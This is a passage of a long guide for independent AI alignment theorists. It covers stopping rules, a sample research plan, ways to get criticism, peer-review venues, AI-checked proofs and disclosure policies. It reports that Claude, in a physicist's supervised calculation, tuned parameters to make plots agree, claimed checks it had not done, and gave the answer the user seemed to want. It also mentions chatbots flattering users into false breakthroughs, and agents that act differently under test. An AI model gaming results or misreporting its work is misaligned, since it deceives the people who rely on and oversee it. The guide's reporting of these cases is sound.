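Under *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT says the obvious way to test someone's ability is to pay them to investigate from scratch for one to four years, but that this is expensive for everybody. TsviBT has suggested a cheaper test to about ten people, which is to take a job, spend five hours a week on alignment, start writing about it, and do more if they make progress. At that pace, matching the hours of a full-time 12-week trial would take almost two years.

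TsviBT doesn't know whether this has worked for any of them, and suspects that people with jobs tend to adopt their employer's opinions or run out of energy for original work. But some people who later worked at MIRI, including TsviBT, may have started roughly this way. TsviBT's impression is that most people who are getting nowhere notice fairly soon and give up, though the work may need perseverance, so some of them may be giving up too early.

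### Reviews and deadlines

Steven Byrnes ends most years by publishing a review of his research and a plan for the next year, although he skipped 2023. In the 2024 review, *My AGI safety research*, he paused his main project, explaining how human social instincts work in the brain, until he had thought hard about what further work on it would do for AI safety. He expected to start 2025 with broader questions and eventually return to neuroscience. In the 2025 edition, he wrote that the break was dragging on, though he had published three posts on social drives.

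The second review also describes a good decision to stop. Byrnes had wanted to understand why other alignment researchers were more optimistic than he was, and published two long posts about it. He made notes for a third, on a world with several powerful AI systems, but was still confused about a lot of it. By then he had come to think that a single system would probably dominate, which would make the question moot, so he set it aside for the time being. This roughly fits Hobbhahn's test, because more work might have cleared up the confusion but probably wouldn't have affected anything Byrnes did next.

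For 2026, Byrnes planned to make progress either toward solving the alignment problem for brain-like AI or toward proving that no solution exists. One of his next steps was to ask what would happen if an AI had something like human social instincts, and in July 2026 he published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. Anyone can compare his plan with his posts. Someone on a 12-month grant would need to make that kind of comparison every two or three months, because a yearly review would come when the money had run out.

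External deadlines can also help, at least with writing. In November 2025, Abram Demski wrote a post every day at Inkhaven, a writing residency. It was exhausting, but in *Understanding Trust project update* he calls it a big success because he finally wrote about many things he had been meaning to for some time, though perhaps in rougher form. He had also hoped to produce videos of his project meetings that year, but he dislikes listening to himself and found the editing difficult, and by January 2026 he had uploaded only two. The daily deadline helped Demski publish ideas he already had, but his experience doesn't show whether it would help anyone find new ones.

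Some people arrange for company instead. Altair paid graduate students to sit nearby, and Byrnes has an accountability buddy as well as to-do lists, calendars and time-tracking software. A companion usually can't judge the research, but can help the researcher put in the hours, keep a copy of the plan and ask about it on the agreed date.

The end of a grant is also a deadline. LTFF's managers had a higher bar for renewals than for first grants, and other funders are likely to look closely at what the first grant produced. Hobbhahn advises people who want several more years of funding to aim to show that they have a solid plan and can carry it out. Someone who would rather get a job should aim to show that they understand current research in their area and can contribute to it. Either way, the evidence has to exist before the money runs out. Funders can be slow to reply, so it would be wise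 to apply with at least three months of funding left.

### Stopping a project

A researcher can follow TsviBT's advice to stay with a question for years and still drop a particular approach to it after two months. Byrnes has worked on the same basic problem since 2019 and has put several lines of work aside in that time. A stopping rule should therefore specify whether the researcher will drop the question or only the approach.

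Researchers disagree about how much evidence they need before dropping an idea. A commenter on *Most people start with the same few bad ideas* worried that people abandon ideas too early because the ideas aren't guaranteed to work, when they should ask whether the ideas are guaranteed to fail. Wentworth replied that nobody in a pre-paradigmatic field can prove that an idea will fail. He thinks most people should drop ideas that look unlikely to work, especially if one or two others are already examining them.

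Steinhardt has a higher standard for ruling out an idea, which losing motivation after a few failed attempts doesn't meet. Steinhardt advises pessimistic researchers to look for a solid argument that the approach can't work. When Steinhardt does this and finds none, the approach often starts to look more promising.

Wentworth's standard is enough for choosing what to do next month, because the theorist only has to find something more promising. A theorist who wants to tell other people that an approach is dead should meet Steinhardt's standard, since those people may abandon the approach as a result. Turner gives one sign that a researcher should pause rather than stop. If every line of thought leads back to the same confusion about a piece of mathematics, the researcher probably lacks some basic knowledge and should learn it.

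Stopping may be harder when a donor has paid for a full year. Stopping early is easier to discuss before anything has gone wrong, so a theorist can ask at the start whether the funder would prefer a refund of the unspent money (which LTFF apparently sometimes accepted) or a new research question, and whether the grant can cover a month or two of job hunting.

### A plan for Ruth

Ruth wants to know how accurately an agent with K memory states can predict its environment. Her project has three steps, and she will stop if any of them fails. She gives herself a 30% chance of proving a lemma in eight weeks, a 70% chance that a two-week literature search won't turn up an existing answer, and a 60% chance that her idea will survive a one-week check of small cases. Dividing each step's chance of failure by its length in weeks gives about 0.09 for the lemma, 0.15 for the search and 0.4 for the check.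 She should start with the highest number, so the check comes first, then the search, then the lemma. This order takes 5.6 weeks on average, compared with 6.1 if she does the search before the check.

Ruth's check tests whether the difficult part of her question, updating memory one observation at a time, adds to the error. With two possible observations, there are 16 possible rules for updating two memory states, 729 for three and 65,536 for four, so a computer can try them all. Ruth compares the best rule with an imaginary agent that sees whole histories and can sort them into K groups in any way. If the best rule does as well as the imaginary agent every time, updating step by step adds no error in these cases, and the textbook calculation she has already done may be most of the answer.

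| Weeks | Milestone | Reason to change course |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out whether step-by-step updating adds to the error in several small environments | It adds nothing in any of them |
| 2–3 | Name the closest known result and explain how hers would differ | Someone has already answered the question |
| 4–5 | Define the error and the family of environments, and test both on an agent with one memory state and an agent with unlimited memory | The definitions give a wrong answer that she can't repair |
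| 6–13 | Prove a limit on the error of the best agent with K memory states | See the stopping rule |
| 14 | Publish a short post on the proof or the failed attempts | |
| 15–36 | Find an environment where the error comes close to the limit | The gap remains large and she has no new way to narrow it |
| 37–52 | Apply for more funding or for jobs, and write the full paper | |

At the start of week 6, Ruth has an AI system look for a proof and a counterexample, since finding either could save her most of the eight weeks. At the end of week 9, she writes down why each attempt so far has failed and checks whether the reasons are the same.

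Her stopping rule applies at the end of week 13. If she has proved the lemma for a family of environments that one of her correspondents cares about, she continues. If she hasn't, but can explain why her attempts failed and describe an approach that avoids the problem, she gets a single four-week extension. Otherwise she drops this version of the question and spends a week deciding whether another of her five versions is worth the remaining nine months. If none is, she offers to return the money.

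Ruth gives the rule to a friend, who will phone her on the last day of week 13. Unlike the former MIRI contractor, she will have someone to hold her to the date. The friend doesn't need to understand the mathematics to ask Ruth which conditions she has met.

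## Getting criticism without colleagues

Ruth's friend can tell whether she has met her conditions, but not whether her definitions make sense. In an organization, a colleague might spot a bad definition before Ruth had spent a week on it. Without colleagues, she has to look for errors herself, persuade strangers to look, or ask an AI system. These tend to catch different mistakes.

### Builder/Breaker

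Builder/Breaker is an exercise in which a builder proposes a way to make AI safe and a breaker tries to show why it must fail. Two people can play it, or a theorist can take both parts. A game goes roughly like this:

1. The builder describes a proposal in enough detail to say what the AI system does, who checks it, and why the outcome should be safe.
2. The breaker assumes that everyone follows the proposal exactly, and tells a specific story in which it still ends badly.
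3. The builder changes the proposal to rule out that story.
4. The breaker attacks the new version, and they continue until one of them has nothing left to try.
5. They look for a reason that the failures have in common.

Suppose Ruth plays alone, starting from the theorem that capable agents contain world models. As builder, she proposes that an observer extract the agent's model and use it to simulate every plan before the agent carries it out. People then veto any plan whose simulated outcome is bad.

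As breaker, she points out that the observer can only describe the world in terms people already have. If a plan does harm through an undiscovered chemical, the simulation won't show it. The builder adds a second AI system that finds what is missing and explains it to people. The breaker asks why anyone should believe the explanations. The second system would have to understand more than people do and report it honestly, and nobody knew how to build such a system in the first place.

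The proposal has become more complicated, but the hard part has only moved from one component to another. This is called a shell game, after the swindle in which the pea is always under a different shell. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT says that beginners should mainly play with full proposals for safe AI, because otherwise they won't learn about shell games. Someone who worked only on extracting the model could spend years improving the method while leaving the honesty problem to whoever builds the second system.

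TsviBT tells people to play the game five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, and considers this some of the most important advice in the post. The post doesn't offer evidence for those numbers. But the game takes little time, and finding a fatal flaw in an afternoon may save a theorist months of work.

In the last step, Ruth might conclude that no way of vetting plans can work unless people can recognize every harmful outcome. She then attacks that claim too, noting that a system that only schedules trains may be safe without meeting that standard, and limits the claim to systems that act freely in the world. TsviBT also suggests asking "How could I have thought that faster?" Ruth could have asked at the start who would supply the list of things to watch for.

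Playing alone can help a theorist find flaws that follow from what they already know, but it can't show them a paper they haven't read, and they can easily miss an assumption that both players share. Both of Ruth's players assumed that the agent chooses the same way during the observer's tests as it does afterwards, but an agent that could recognize a test might choose differently.

People also go easy on ideas they like, especially if they hope an idea will bring them funding or collaborators. They may raise only the objections they can already answer. TsviBT counts doubt as real only if it could thoroughly convince the theorist, at the core of the intuition, that the idea won't work. It may help to write down three objections before answering any, or to exchange proposals with a theorist who has no stake in the idea. TsviBT doesn't want people to crush "butterfly ideas", new ideas that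 are still too fragile for this treatment, so a theorist might wait a few days before attacking one.

### Asking other people

Experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them. According to Wentworth, this is partly because explaining what is wrong with an idea and arguing about it takes a lot of work, and partly because there are too many posts to read. They are much more likely to say what they think if the author messages them to ask.

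The Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment theory, describes the feedback on online forums as extremely uneven. A few papers attract deep scrutiny, but experts often closely review only the most popular work. An older independent researcher similarly warned Wentworth's readers that many regulars on the forum prefer particular problems and styles of research, so a good new idea may attract no interest there.

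Silence is therefore weak evidence about quality. Suppose that 20% of good posts and 5% of poor posts get a substantive comment. If an author initially thinks a post is equally likely to be good or poor, the lack of a substantive comment lowers the chance that it is good from 50% to about 46%, while receiving one raises it to 80%.

Silence is stronger evidence that a question is poor when the researcher has asked people directly. Suppose a question is equally likely to be good or poor, and each expert would answer a good one half the time and a poor one 30% of the time. If five experts decide separately and none of them answers, the chance that the question is good falls from 50% to about 16%.

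Praise can be misleading too, as when Altair's listeners were polite about the optimization work but didn't use it. *Research Without Permission* is a personal account by a newcomer to AI safety who does not work on theory. Loyal readers of the writer's essays on Substack, a newsletter site, were encouraging but never challenged a premise. Strangers on AI forums challenged the ideas thoughtfully and specifically, and the writer valued this more because they had no reason to be kind.

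Besides showing somebody the plan, as Hobbhahn advises, researchers can get more feedback by sharing intermediate work. Daniel Eth suggested this in a report on LTFF grants, which the forum post *Independent research* quotes. Eth also thought long-term independent researchers risk losing touch with what a field cares about.

Criticism is probably most useful to a theorist just before a long proof. A reader of the plan can say that someone has already answered the question or that nobody needs the answer. Once the theorist has a definition and a worked example, a reader can also say whether the definition captures the right idea. If the theorist heard the same criticism only after working on the proof for eight weeks, that work would be wasted.

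Ruth reaches this point at the end of week 5. She writes to a researcher whose work she has used:

> **Subject: One question about a definition**
>
> I'm trying to prove how accurately an agent with K memory states can predict its environment. I measure the error as the average squared difference between the agent's prediction and the true probability. Suppose a light has a 50% chance of coming on at almost every step, but once in a thousand steps the history makes it 90%. An agent that always predicts 50% has an average squared error of only 0.00016, although it is off by 40 percentage points when the rare history occurs. Would you use a result about the average, or only one that covers the worst case? If you wouldn't use either, please tell me that too. I start the proof on Monday, and your answer would change what I try to prove. I've attached two pages, but you don't need them to answer.

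The researcher can answer in one line, and Ruth has made it easy to send bad news. She also gives the example before the general question, an order Wentworth recommends for posts because even people with a technical background often skip dense mathematics. If Ruth gets no answer, she can send one reminder and then ask somebody else.

Other people can recognize a known result in unfamiliar language, notice that a definition misses the point, or say that they wouldn't use the answer. They are less likely to find a sign error on page 30 of a stranger's proof. Critics with a very different approach may also reject the whole project, and it can be hard to find out why. A commenter suggested that TsviBT hold a public dialogue with someone more hopeful about agent foundations. TsviBT was willing, but thought it would be hard to find the exact source of the disagreement.

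Asking for criticism may be easier in person. ILIAD, a conference on mathematical alignment research, announced a five-day meeting for more than 100 people in 2026. Participants can propose and lead their own sessions, so Ruth could hold one about her definition. ILIAD offered help with travel and accommodation for its 2025 meeting to people who needed it, but warned that it might not have enough for everyone.

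### The Dovetail fellowship

Some theorists get regular criticism by joining a small group. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a paid fellowship in agent foundations that Alex Altair advertised in September 2024, which became the start of Dovetail. Altair had a $60,000 grant from LTFF and received 14 applications. He interviewed four people and accepted three, and a participant from his earlier AI Safety Camp project became the fourth fellow. He turned down some applicants because they knew too little mathematics and others because they were too advanced for him to help.

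Altair paid the fellows $25 an hour. By mid-February 2025 he had spent about $24,000 on their pay, for roughly 1,000 hours of work. Most of the other costs were small, including $2,600 for a website and $240 for copy-editing.

The fellows spent most of the first three months getting up to speed, as the participants in Altair's camp project had done. They wrote four explanations of existing ideas, two posts with small original results, and two posts on ideas they hadn't yet formalized. They produced no papers. Altair thought this was partly because he lacked skill and partly because agent foundations research usually takes longer than three months to produce anything useful. He extended the fellowship by four months.

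The group gave its members more company than criticism of their research. Altair set up a chat server and invited outside researchers, and the fellows began meeting on their own to read papers and textbooks. But each fellow had chosen a different project, so they collaborated less and Altair had trouble following the details. The weekly meetings were mostly brief check-ins. Altair later wished he had asked the fellows to present their projects to one another after a few weeks, and thought some of them would have been just as happy to work on a shared problem.

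Dovetail then received money from ARIA, the British public funder, for a larger version. Dovetail (2025) advertised ten-week fellowships that could be extended to a full year, paid at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year. The group planned two to five meetings a week, one-on-one check-ins, and a write-up at the end. It expected fellows to take about six weeks to get up to speed. The first fellows had worked about 240 hours each, which is also six full-time weeks.

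One advertised project was to extend the theorem about world models to a more plausible set of goals. Cifuentes, working at Dovetail with ARIA funding, did this in the paper that Ruth found while choosing her question. The original proof requires an agent to be competent at a number of goals that grows doubly exponentially with their depth. Cifuentes's proof requires competence only at goals made up of two alternatives, and the number of these grows singly exponentially. This shows that a group of this kind can produce theorems as well as explanations, but not that its meetings caused the result.

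### Peer review for outsiders

Ruth doesn't need an employer to submit a paper for peer review. ILIAD (2025) published nine papers from its first conference and reported that the process took more than eight months. The organizers randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the second issue, they planned to finish within two months and pay about $200 for a useful review or about $400 for an excellent one. Each reviewer would also write a short public abstract to help readers decide whether to read the paper.

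The same community now supports a permanent journal. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on October 22 that *The Alignment Journal* was open for submissions. It accepts manuscripts in any format, pays reviewers, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Authors must first post the paper under their own names on a standard preprint server.

The Alignment Journal judges papers on correctness, insight and value. To meet the value standard, a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The journal welcomes negative results, including failed attempts at formalization if the author can explain the failure. It usually rejects agendas and opinion pieces without sending them to reviewers if they lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Riedel, one of the managing editors, expects to reject weak submissions by hand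 for now, whether or not an AI system wrote them.

The Alignment Journal may take a while to find reviewers. In October 2026, it listed four papers under review, and none had all the reviewers it needed. Cifuentes's paper had one of two. Anyone can volunteer to review a listed paper. An independent theorist with relevant knowledge could earn some money this way and learn how others judge such work.

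Established conferences are another option, though small administrative rules can delay outsiders. The conference Algorithmic Learning Theory takes submissions through a website called OpenReview (*Submission instructions*, 2026). A new OpenReview account works at once if it has an institutional email address, but otherwise approval can take up to two weeks. The conference's reviewers may also ignore anything after the first 12 pages, so an author can't count on them to check a long proof.

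A good reviewer can find gaps in an argument, missing literature and exaggerated claims, and has agreed to spend time looking. But the review comes after the author has finished the paper, too late to prevent months of work on a bad definition.

Many researchers with employers also publish without an independent check. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample was very small, Navaie coded it alone, and it covered mainly experimental areas, so it is weak evidence about theorists. Navaie is working on a larger sample.

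### False breakthroughs with chatbots

An AI system will read a draft at once, which is tempting for someone who has waited weeks for a human reply. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), by the LessWrong user eggsyntax, warned that a growing number of people wrongly believed they had made a discovery with a large language model (LLM). Typically, the model had confirmed the breakthrough over a long conversation or had stored information about the user from earlier ones, and it might also have praised the user's brilliance.

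Several other warning signs would fit an honest alignment theorist. The person has never published peer-reviewed research, combines ideas from several fields, invents terms, and can't get experts to reply. Wentworth even recommends bringing in unusual knowledge from elsewhere. The signs are a reason to check the work, but they can't settle whether it is any good. eggsyntax recommends three checks:

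1. Give a document describing the work to a leading model with no memory of the project, and ask for a careful critical analysis. The request shouldn't reveal whose work it is, because models often reassure an author. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and don't show it to the model that helped with the work, which may argue the criticism away.
2. State a specific hypothesis that makes numerical predictions, register the predictions publicly, and run an experiment that could prove them wrong.
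3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, explain which tests it has passed, and politely ask people for feedback.

The second check doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics, as eggsyntax acknowledges in a footnote. One commenter thought it too narrow even for science, since researchers also explain existing results and build new tools. The commenter would ask whether people know the state of the field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to others. eggsyntax mostly agreed, but worried that readers who had been fooled would treat any exception as permission to skip the test. The commenter's questions are more useful to a theorist, whose closest substitute for an experiment is to test a definition on cases chosen in advance.

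Another reader was in the middle of such a project when the warning appeared, and felt crushed on recognizing the signs. But the reader half decided that the warning didn't apply, because the AI system had only helped to organize the reasoning. Experts didn't answer, and the reader didn't want to post the ideas publicly in case they were good. Peer review seemed the only option, because reviewers would have to make an honest attempt to evaluate the work. However, an editor could reject the paper before reviewers saw it, and the reader could have asked for criticism much earlier by sharing one small piece.

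### Supervising an AI system

Experts can also get wrong answers from a model, but they have better ways of noticing. In *Vibe physics*, published by Anthropic, the Harvard physicist Schwartz (2026) describes supervising the company's Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical physics calculation in December 2025. He gave it only written instructions and never edited its files. He chose a problem that he was confident he could solve himself.

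After three days, Claude had produced a 20-page draft that looked professional. Schwartz then read it closely and found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree. In a later version, Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because it looked too large, and smoothed a curve. The central formula was also wrong, because Claude had copied it unchanged from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that this was the problem.

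Claude sometimes reported that it had verified a result without checking it. When Schwartz pressed it hard on a point, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want, even without a good reason. It also tended to stop looking after finding one error, so he kept asking until it found nothing new. With 50 to 60 hours of his supervision, Claude completed a paper in two weeks that Schwartz thinks would have taken him three to five months alone.

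Schwartz also had OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini check the calculations. The models caught one another's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. When all three agreed, the result was usually right, but he found a few cases where they had all missed the same terms.

This is a good reason not to treat several models as independent reviewers. If three models each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 0.8% of errors will get past all three. If they always miss the same errors, 20% will still get through.

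Schwartz found many of the errors by asking for standard checks, such as whether a formula gives the right answer in a simple case. A beginner may not know which checks to ask for, but Ruth can reuse the two cases she tested her definitions on. An agent with unlimited memory should have no prediction error in her setting, and an agent with one memory state should make the same prediction every time. If a model's formula fails either test, something is wrong, even if the explanation sounds confident.

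### Machine-checked proofs

Models have improved a lot since Schwartz's experiment. By late 2026, AI systems had proved major open theorems and could write proofs in Lean, a computer language for mathematics. A small program checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from fixed logical rules. A model's explanation can convince an author that a gap in an ordinary written proof doesn't matter, but the checker will reject a Lean proof with a gap.

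AI systems have made one kind of criticism, the checking of proofs, much cheaper. In early 2025, Altair tried to hire people to write Lean proofs of two known theorems about when a system must contain a model of whatever it controls. Many contractors were interested, but he decided the work would cost far too much for what it was worth. Ruth can now ask an AI system to write her lemma in Lean instead of finding a mathematician willing to check every line. She still has to read the definitions and the final statement, and have Lean list the assumptions the proof relies on.

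A proof can be correct even if its definitions don't capture what the researcher meant to study. Suppose Ruth's definition accidentally lets the agent's predictions depend on how many steps have passed. An agent with a single memory state could then perfectly predict a light that flashes once every hundred steps, because the step count would show where it was in the cycle. Lean would accept a proof that one memory state is enough for any repeating pattern, but the theorem wouldn't be about the agents Ruth wanted to study, which have to remember their place in the cycle.

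An AI system can help her find such mistakes if she asks for something she can check. For example, she might ask for an agent that meets her definition of limited memory but obviously has more memory than she intended. If the answer is the agent with the free clock, she can confirm the problem herself in a minute. She would learn very little from an answer that only praised the definition as elegant.

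Testing whether a definition describes the real world is harder. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), another paper under review at the Alignment Journal, examines when an AI system with catastrophic values could pass an imperfect test of alignment. It defines an agent's values as catastrophic if optimizing for them is certain to push expected human value below a chosen level as the agent's optimization power grows without limit. The paper gives conditions under which developers would deploy such an agent and argues for designs that limit how hard an AI system optimizes.

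Lean could check the mathematics in that argument, but not whether the paper's idealized training resembles what developers do, or whether conclusions about an AI system with unlimited power are a good guide to one that is powerful but limited. Researchers have to argue about those questions using what they know of actual systems, and they may reasonably disagree.

The value of a result is just as hard to check. Schwartz thought the models of early 2026 lacked "taste", a sense of which research directions might lead somewhere. Newer models may be better at this, but a theorist still can't run a program to check whether a model's assessment is right. The Alignment Journal has surveyed automated tools for peer review and considers the strongest language models an obvious way to automate more of it. Its human editors still decide which papers to accept.

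Ruth's question about average and worst-case error is of this kind. An AI system could list the advantages of each measure and perhaps prove a theorem about both. But if she wants someone to use her result to judge whether an agent is safe, she needs to know how much harm a rare wrong prediction could do, and that person is the best one to ask.

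## Writing up partial results

Most theory grants end before the theory is finished, because agent foundations research often takes longer than the few months a typical grant pays for. By contrast, someone who trains a small model and runs an experiment can often get a coherent paper out of three months, even if the results are unexpected, as Alex Altair points out in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. An unexpected result still answers the experimenter's question, but a theorist who fails to prove a statement hasn't shown that it is false, and often can't tell how close they came to a proof.

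A theorist who has promised to publish something will usually have to publish a partial answer. This may still save someone else from repeating the same months of work.

### What is worth publishing

Five kinds of partial result can be useful to other people, under different conditions:

- **A special case** is worth publishing if it contains the difficulty that makes the general problem hard. Readers learn little from a case that the author chose because it was easy.
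- **A failed approach** needs a reason for the failure, preferably one that applies to other approaches too. The obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for tiling agents is an example, and theorists still organize work around it.
- **A clarified definition** should come with a case that the old definition gets wrong and the new one gets right.
- **A conjecture** should be precise enough for someone to refute. The author should say which cases they have checked and where they would look for a counterexample. AI systems can now settle some precise conjectures quickly, so the author should also ask one for a proof and a counterexample before publishing, and report what happened.
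- **An explanation of someone else's result** contains nothing new, but it can help people use a result they would otherwise ignore.

Altair encourages people he mentors to write explanations. He thinks most research is badly explained, because good researchers aren't necessarily good communicators and academic incentives practically require papers to be hard to understand. Beginners have to read those papers anyway, and explaining them forces beginners to find out exactly where their understanding stops. It also gives them practice for writing up their own results.

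Altair admits that the time his fellows spent writing explanations may have delayed other results. Readers can also now ask an AI system to explain almost any paper. Writing an explanation is still useful to the writer, but the explanation should probably offer readers something they can't easily get from a model, such as a worked example or an account of which step is hard.

### Reasoning or results

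In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth advises newcomers to publish the reasoning behind their approach: which problems they consider central and why, which tools or conjectures they think are relevant, and what success would look like. He says theorists should also sketch an experiment that could test their ideas. He wants examples at every stage, before the general explanation.

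Wentworth emphasizes the process because a strategy's quality depends on what actually led someone to choose it, and nothing they write in its defense afterward will improve it. Ruth, for example, could write that limited memory is a central problem in understanding AI systems. It would be more honest to write that she knew about finite automata, looked for a question where they would help, and found that other people had already answered the first two she considered. Readers could then see that she chose the question partly because it suited her, and judge it accordingly. Wentworth expects authors only to trace where their ideas came from, not to formalize every intuition or research every claim.

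The LessWrong user who thinks Wentworth misread Kuhn would put the effort into solving problems that people with other frames already care about, because research that impresses those people shows that at least part of the frame behind it is correct. The user suggests looking for problems that matter to people as different as Nate Soares, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and David Bau, who represent five approaches to alignment. In a later addition to the comment, the user concedes that researchers first have to develop their frames far enough to solve something.

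The history supports the critic's view of how a field gets its first paradigm. Wentworth's passage from Kuhn describes writers on optics arguing with rival schools, but it doesn't show that the arguments helped. In Kuhn's account, optics got its first widely accepted paradigm from Newton, who had experiments and a theory that explained them. But Newton also had to explain his work to others. His 1672 paper on prisms gave few details of the key experiment, some people who tried to repeat it failed, and he spent years answering objections.

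The early history of computer science, which defenders of agent foundations like to cite, gives Wentworth more support. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each published a definition of what can be computed, and each proved that no procedure can tell which logical formulas are provable. The two definitions are equivalent, and Church's came first. But the logician Kurt Gödel wasn't convinced that either captured the idea of computation until he read Turing's explanation of the frame, which starts from what a person can do with pencil and paper.

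Another LessWrong user objects that Kuhn's theory has little clear support beyond the case studies in his book. The user adds that alignment researchers all want to build a safe AI system, so they agree on their goal more than the scientists Kuhn wrote about did.

Some recent evidence comes from alignment theory itself. Within about a year, several groups extended the theorem that capable agents contain world models, without having to adopt anyone's whole view of alignment. Altair's work on optimization got only polite interest. The critic would have predicted this difference, though the comparison is unfair to Altair, who was much less well known and had no theorem to offer.

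Someone with a partial result can't follow either adviser completely. A special case rarely impresses readers who disagree with its author about everything else, so they need some of the reasoning to see why it might matter. But a theorist who has spent a year explaining a frame should be able to point to a problem, even a small one, that the frame made easier to solve. That problem is probably also the best example to open the post with.

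### Forum posts and papers

Altair thinks alignment researchers around LessWrong publish too few academic papers and should try harder to make their work legible to other scientists. But he didn't turn his own fellows' work into papers. He suspected that someone more skilled could have, but that the papers would mostly have wasted readers' time, so he thought it more considerate not to write them. He aims for results and is happy to turn them into papers afterwards, though he is open to the argument that aiming for papers would lead to more results.

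Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports why so many safety researchers avoid academic venues. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, found that they tended to give three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. The first reason hardly applies to someone who works alone, but the second may apply even more, since an independent researcher has no supervisor to teach them the conventions.

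Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect artificial general intelligence within two years may feel they don't have time to write. A three-month delay matters less for a theorem than for an experiment on a model that will soon be obsolete, but a theorist could still lose priority on an obvious extension.

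Staying on the forums has drawbacks too. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. An alignment theorist could easily rediscover existing work in control theory or economics. Krueger also wrote that unsupported claims on LessWrong lead some established academics to conclude that its users are very confident and know very little. Those academics may never read a good post there, or may think less of its author for posting it.

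Altair told Transformer that it is much easier to consider an applicant he already knows than a random person from the internet, whom he has to vet. A peer-reviewed paper can help a stranger pass that vetting. A partial result usually isn't ready for peer review, so it makes sense to publish a short post first, see whether anyone finds an error or a use for it, and write the paper if the result holds up. Someone who already has a complete theorem can post a preprint and a plain explanation at the same time.

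### When polished writing is cheap

Readers used to treat clear prose and a correct proof as signs that an author knew what they were doing. AI systems can now produce both. In a test called First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. AI systems using models available in late May 2026 produced acceptable solutions to seven, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

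In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) describes a move from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance. People have submitted dozens of AI-written proofs to a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to check them. Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it, with correct attribution. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

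Tao also thinks a proof can be too well written. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or a lemma written with unusual care, and these show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain in frustrated notes, but working through it helped him understand how Bourgain thought. An AI system may remove such signs when it polishes a proof. Tao advises authors to describe their false starts and hopes for new venues for negative and partial results, which is encouraging for theorists who have mostly false starts to report.

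Other mathematicians have similar concerns. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Timothy Gowers emphasizes the steps of discovery that authors usually leave out of finished proofs. When Martin Hairer uses AI in his work, he tries to find flaws in the argument, traces its sources, rewrites the text in his own words and discloses any help that affected the mathematics.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted rules meant to ensure that authors understand their papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. For the 2027 conference, authors may submit at most five papers each, under their own names, and every submission is public. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

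Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides but not an AI presenter. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC lists 1,665 submissions. The organizers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, after about 800 in each of the two previous years. Authors won't get decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos help reviewers spot authors who don't understand their own papers.

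These rules make STOC a worse place for unfinished work. The committee explicitly wants complete papers rather than drafts rushed to meet the deadline. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, discusses the change in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026). Authors could previously submit preliminary results and extend them before publication, because reviewers weren't supposed to build on unpublished work. Now that submissions are public, he expects some authors to hold results back or use AI to extend them before submitting. He also worries that reviewers will judge non-native English speakers by their videos.

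Some machine learning conferences have also added limits. For 2027, ICLR allows people who have never published at a major AI conference to submit only one paper, which will affect many independent researchers. NeurIPS (2026) requires that humans substantially write the papers in its position paper track, which is a possible venue for conceptual work.

Since March 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put "LLM output" in a marked block that names the model. This covers text a model wrote, even if a person edited it, and text a person wrote if a model then substantially revised it. Authors may use a model for light editing, or to find facts and develop arguments, as long as they write the sentences themselves. Code needs no label. Software scans posts and rejects those with too much unmarked AI text. LessWrong allows no AI text from first-time writers.

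The moderators' reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. If someone asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author should be able to answer, rather than discover on rereading that a model added the confidence. This matters especially in alignment theory, where many arguments rest on one person's intuitions.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the policy lumps together very different kinds of help. He dictates rough drafts, has a model clean them up in his style, and then edits the result. He asked whether it would be enough for an author to stand by every sentence. A moderator replied that people, including experienced users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether they do. But the moderators accepted light editing of dictated text, and the site's detector hadn't flagged any of the four posts Nanda gave as examples. So a theorist who finds writing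 hard, or who isn't fluent in English, can still dictate a draft and have a model edit it lightly.

The EA Forum (2026) has a looser rule. It scans posts and labels each one with the amount of AI writing it contains, and authors no longer have to disclose it.

An independent theorist can also record a 20-minute whiteboard talk and link to it from the post. This takes an afternoon and lets a skeptical reader quickly see whether the author understands the argument.

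### A template, filled in

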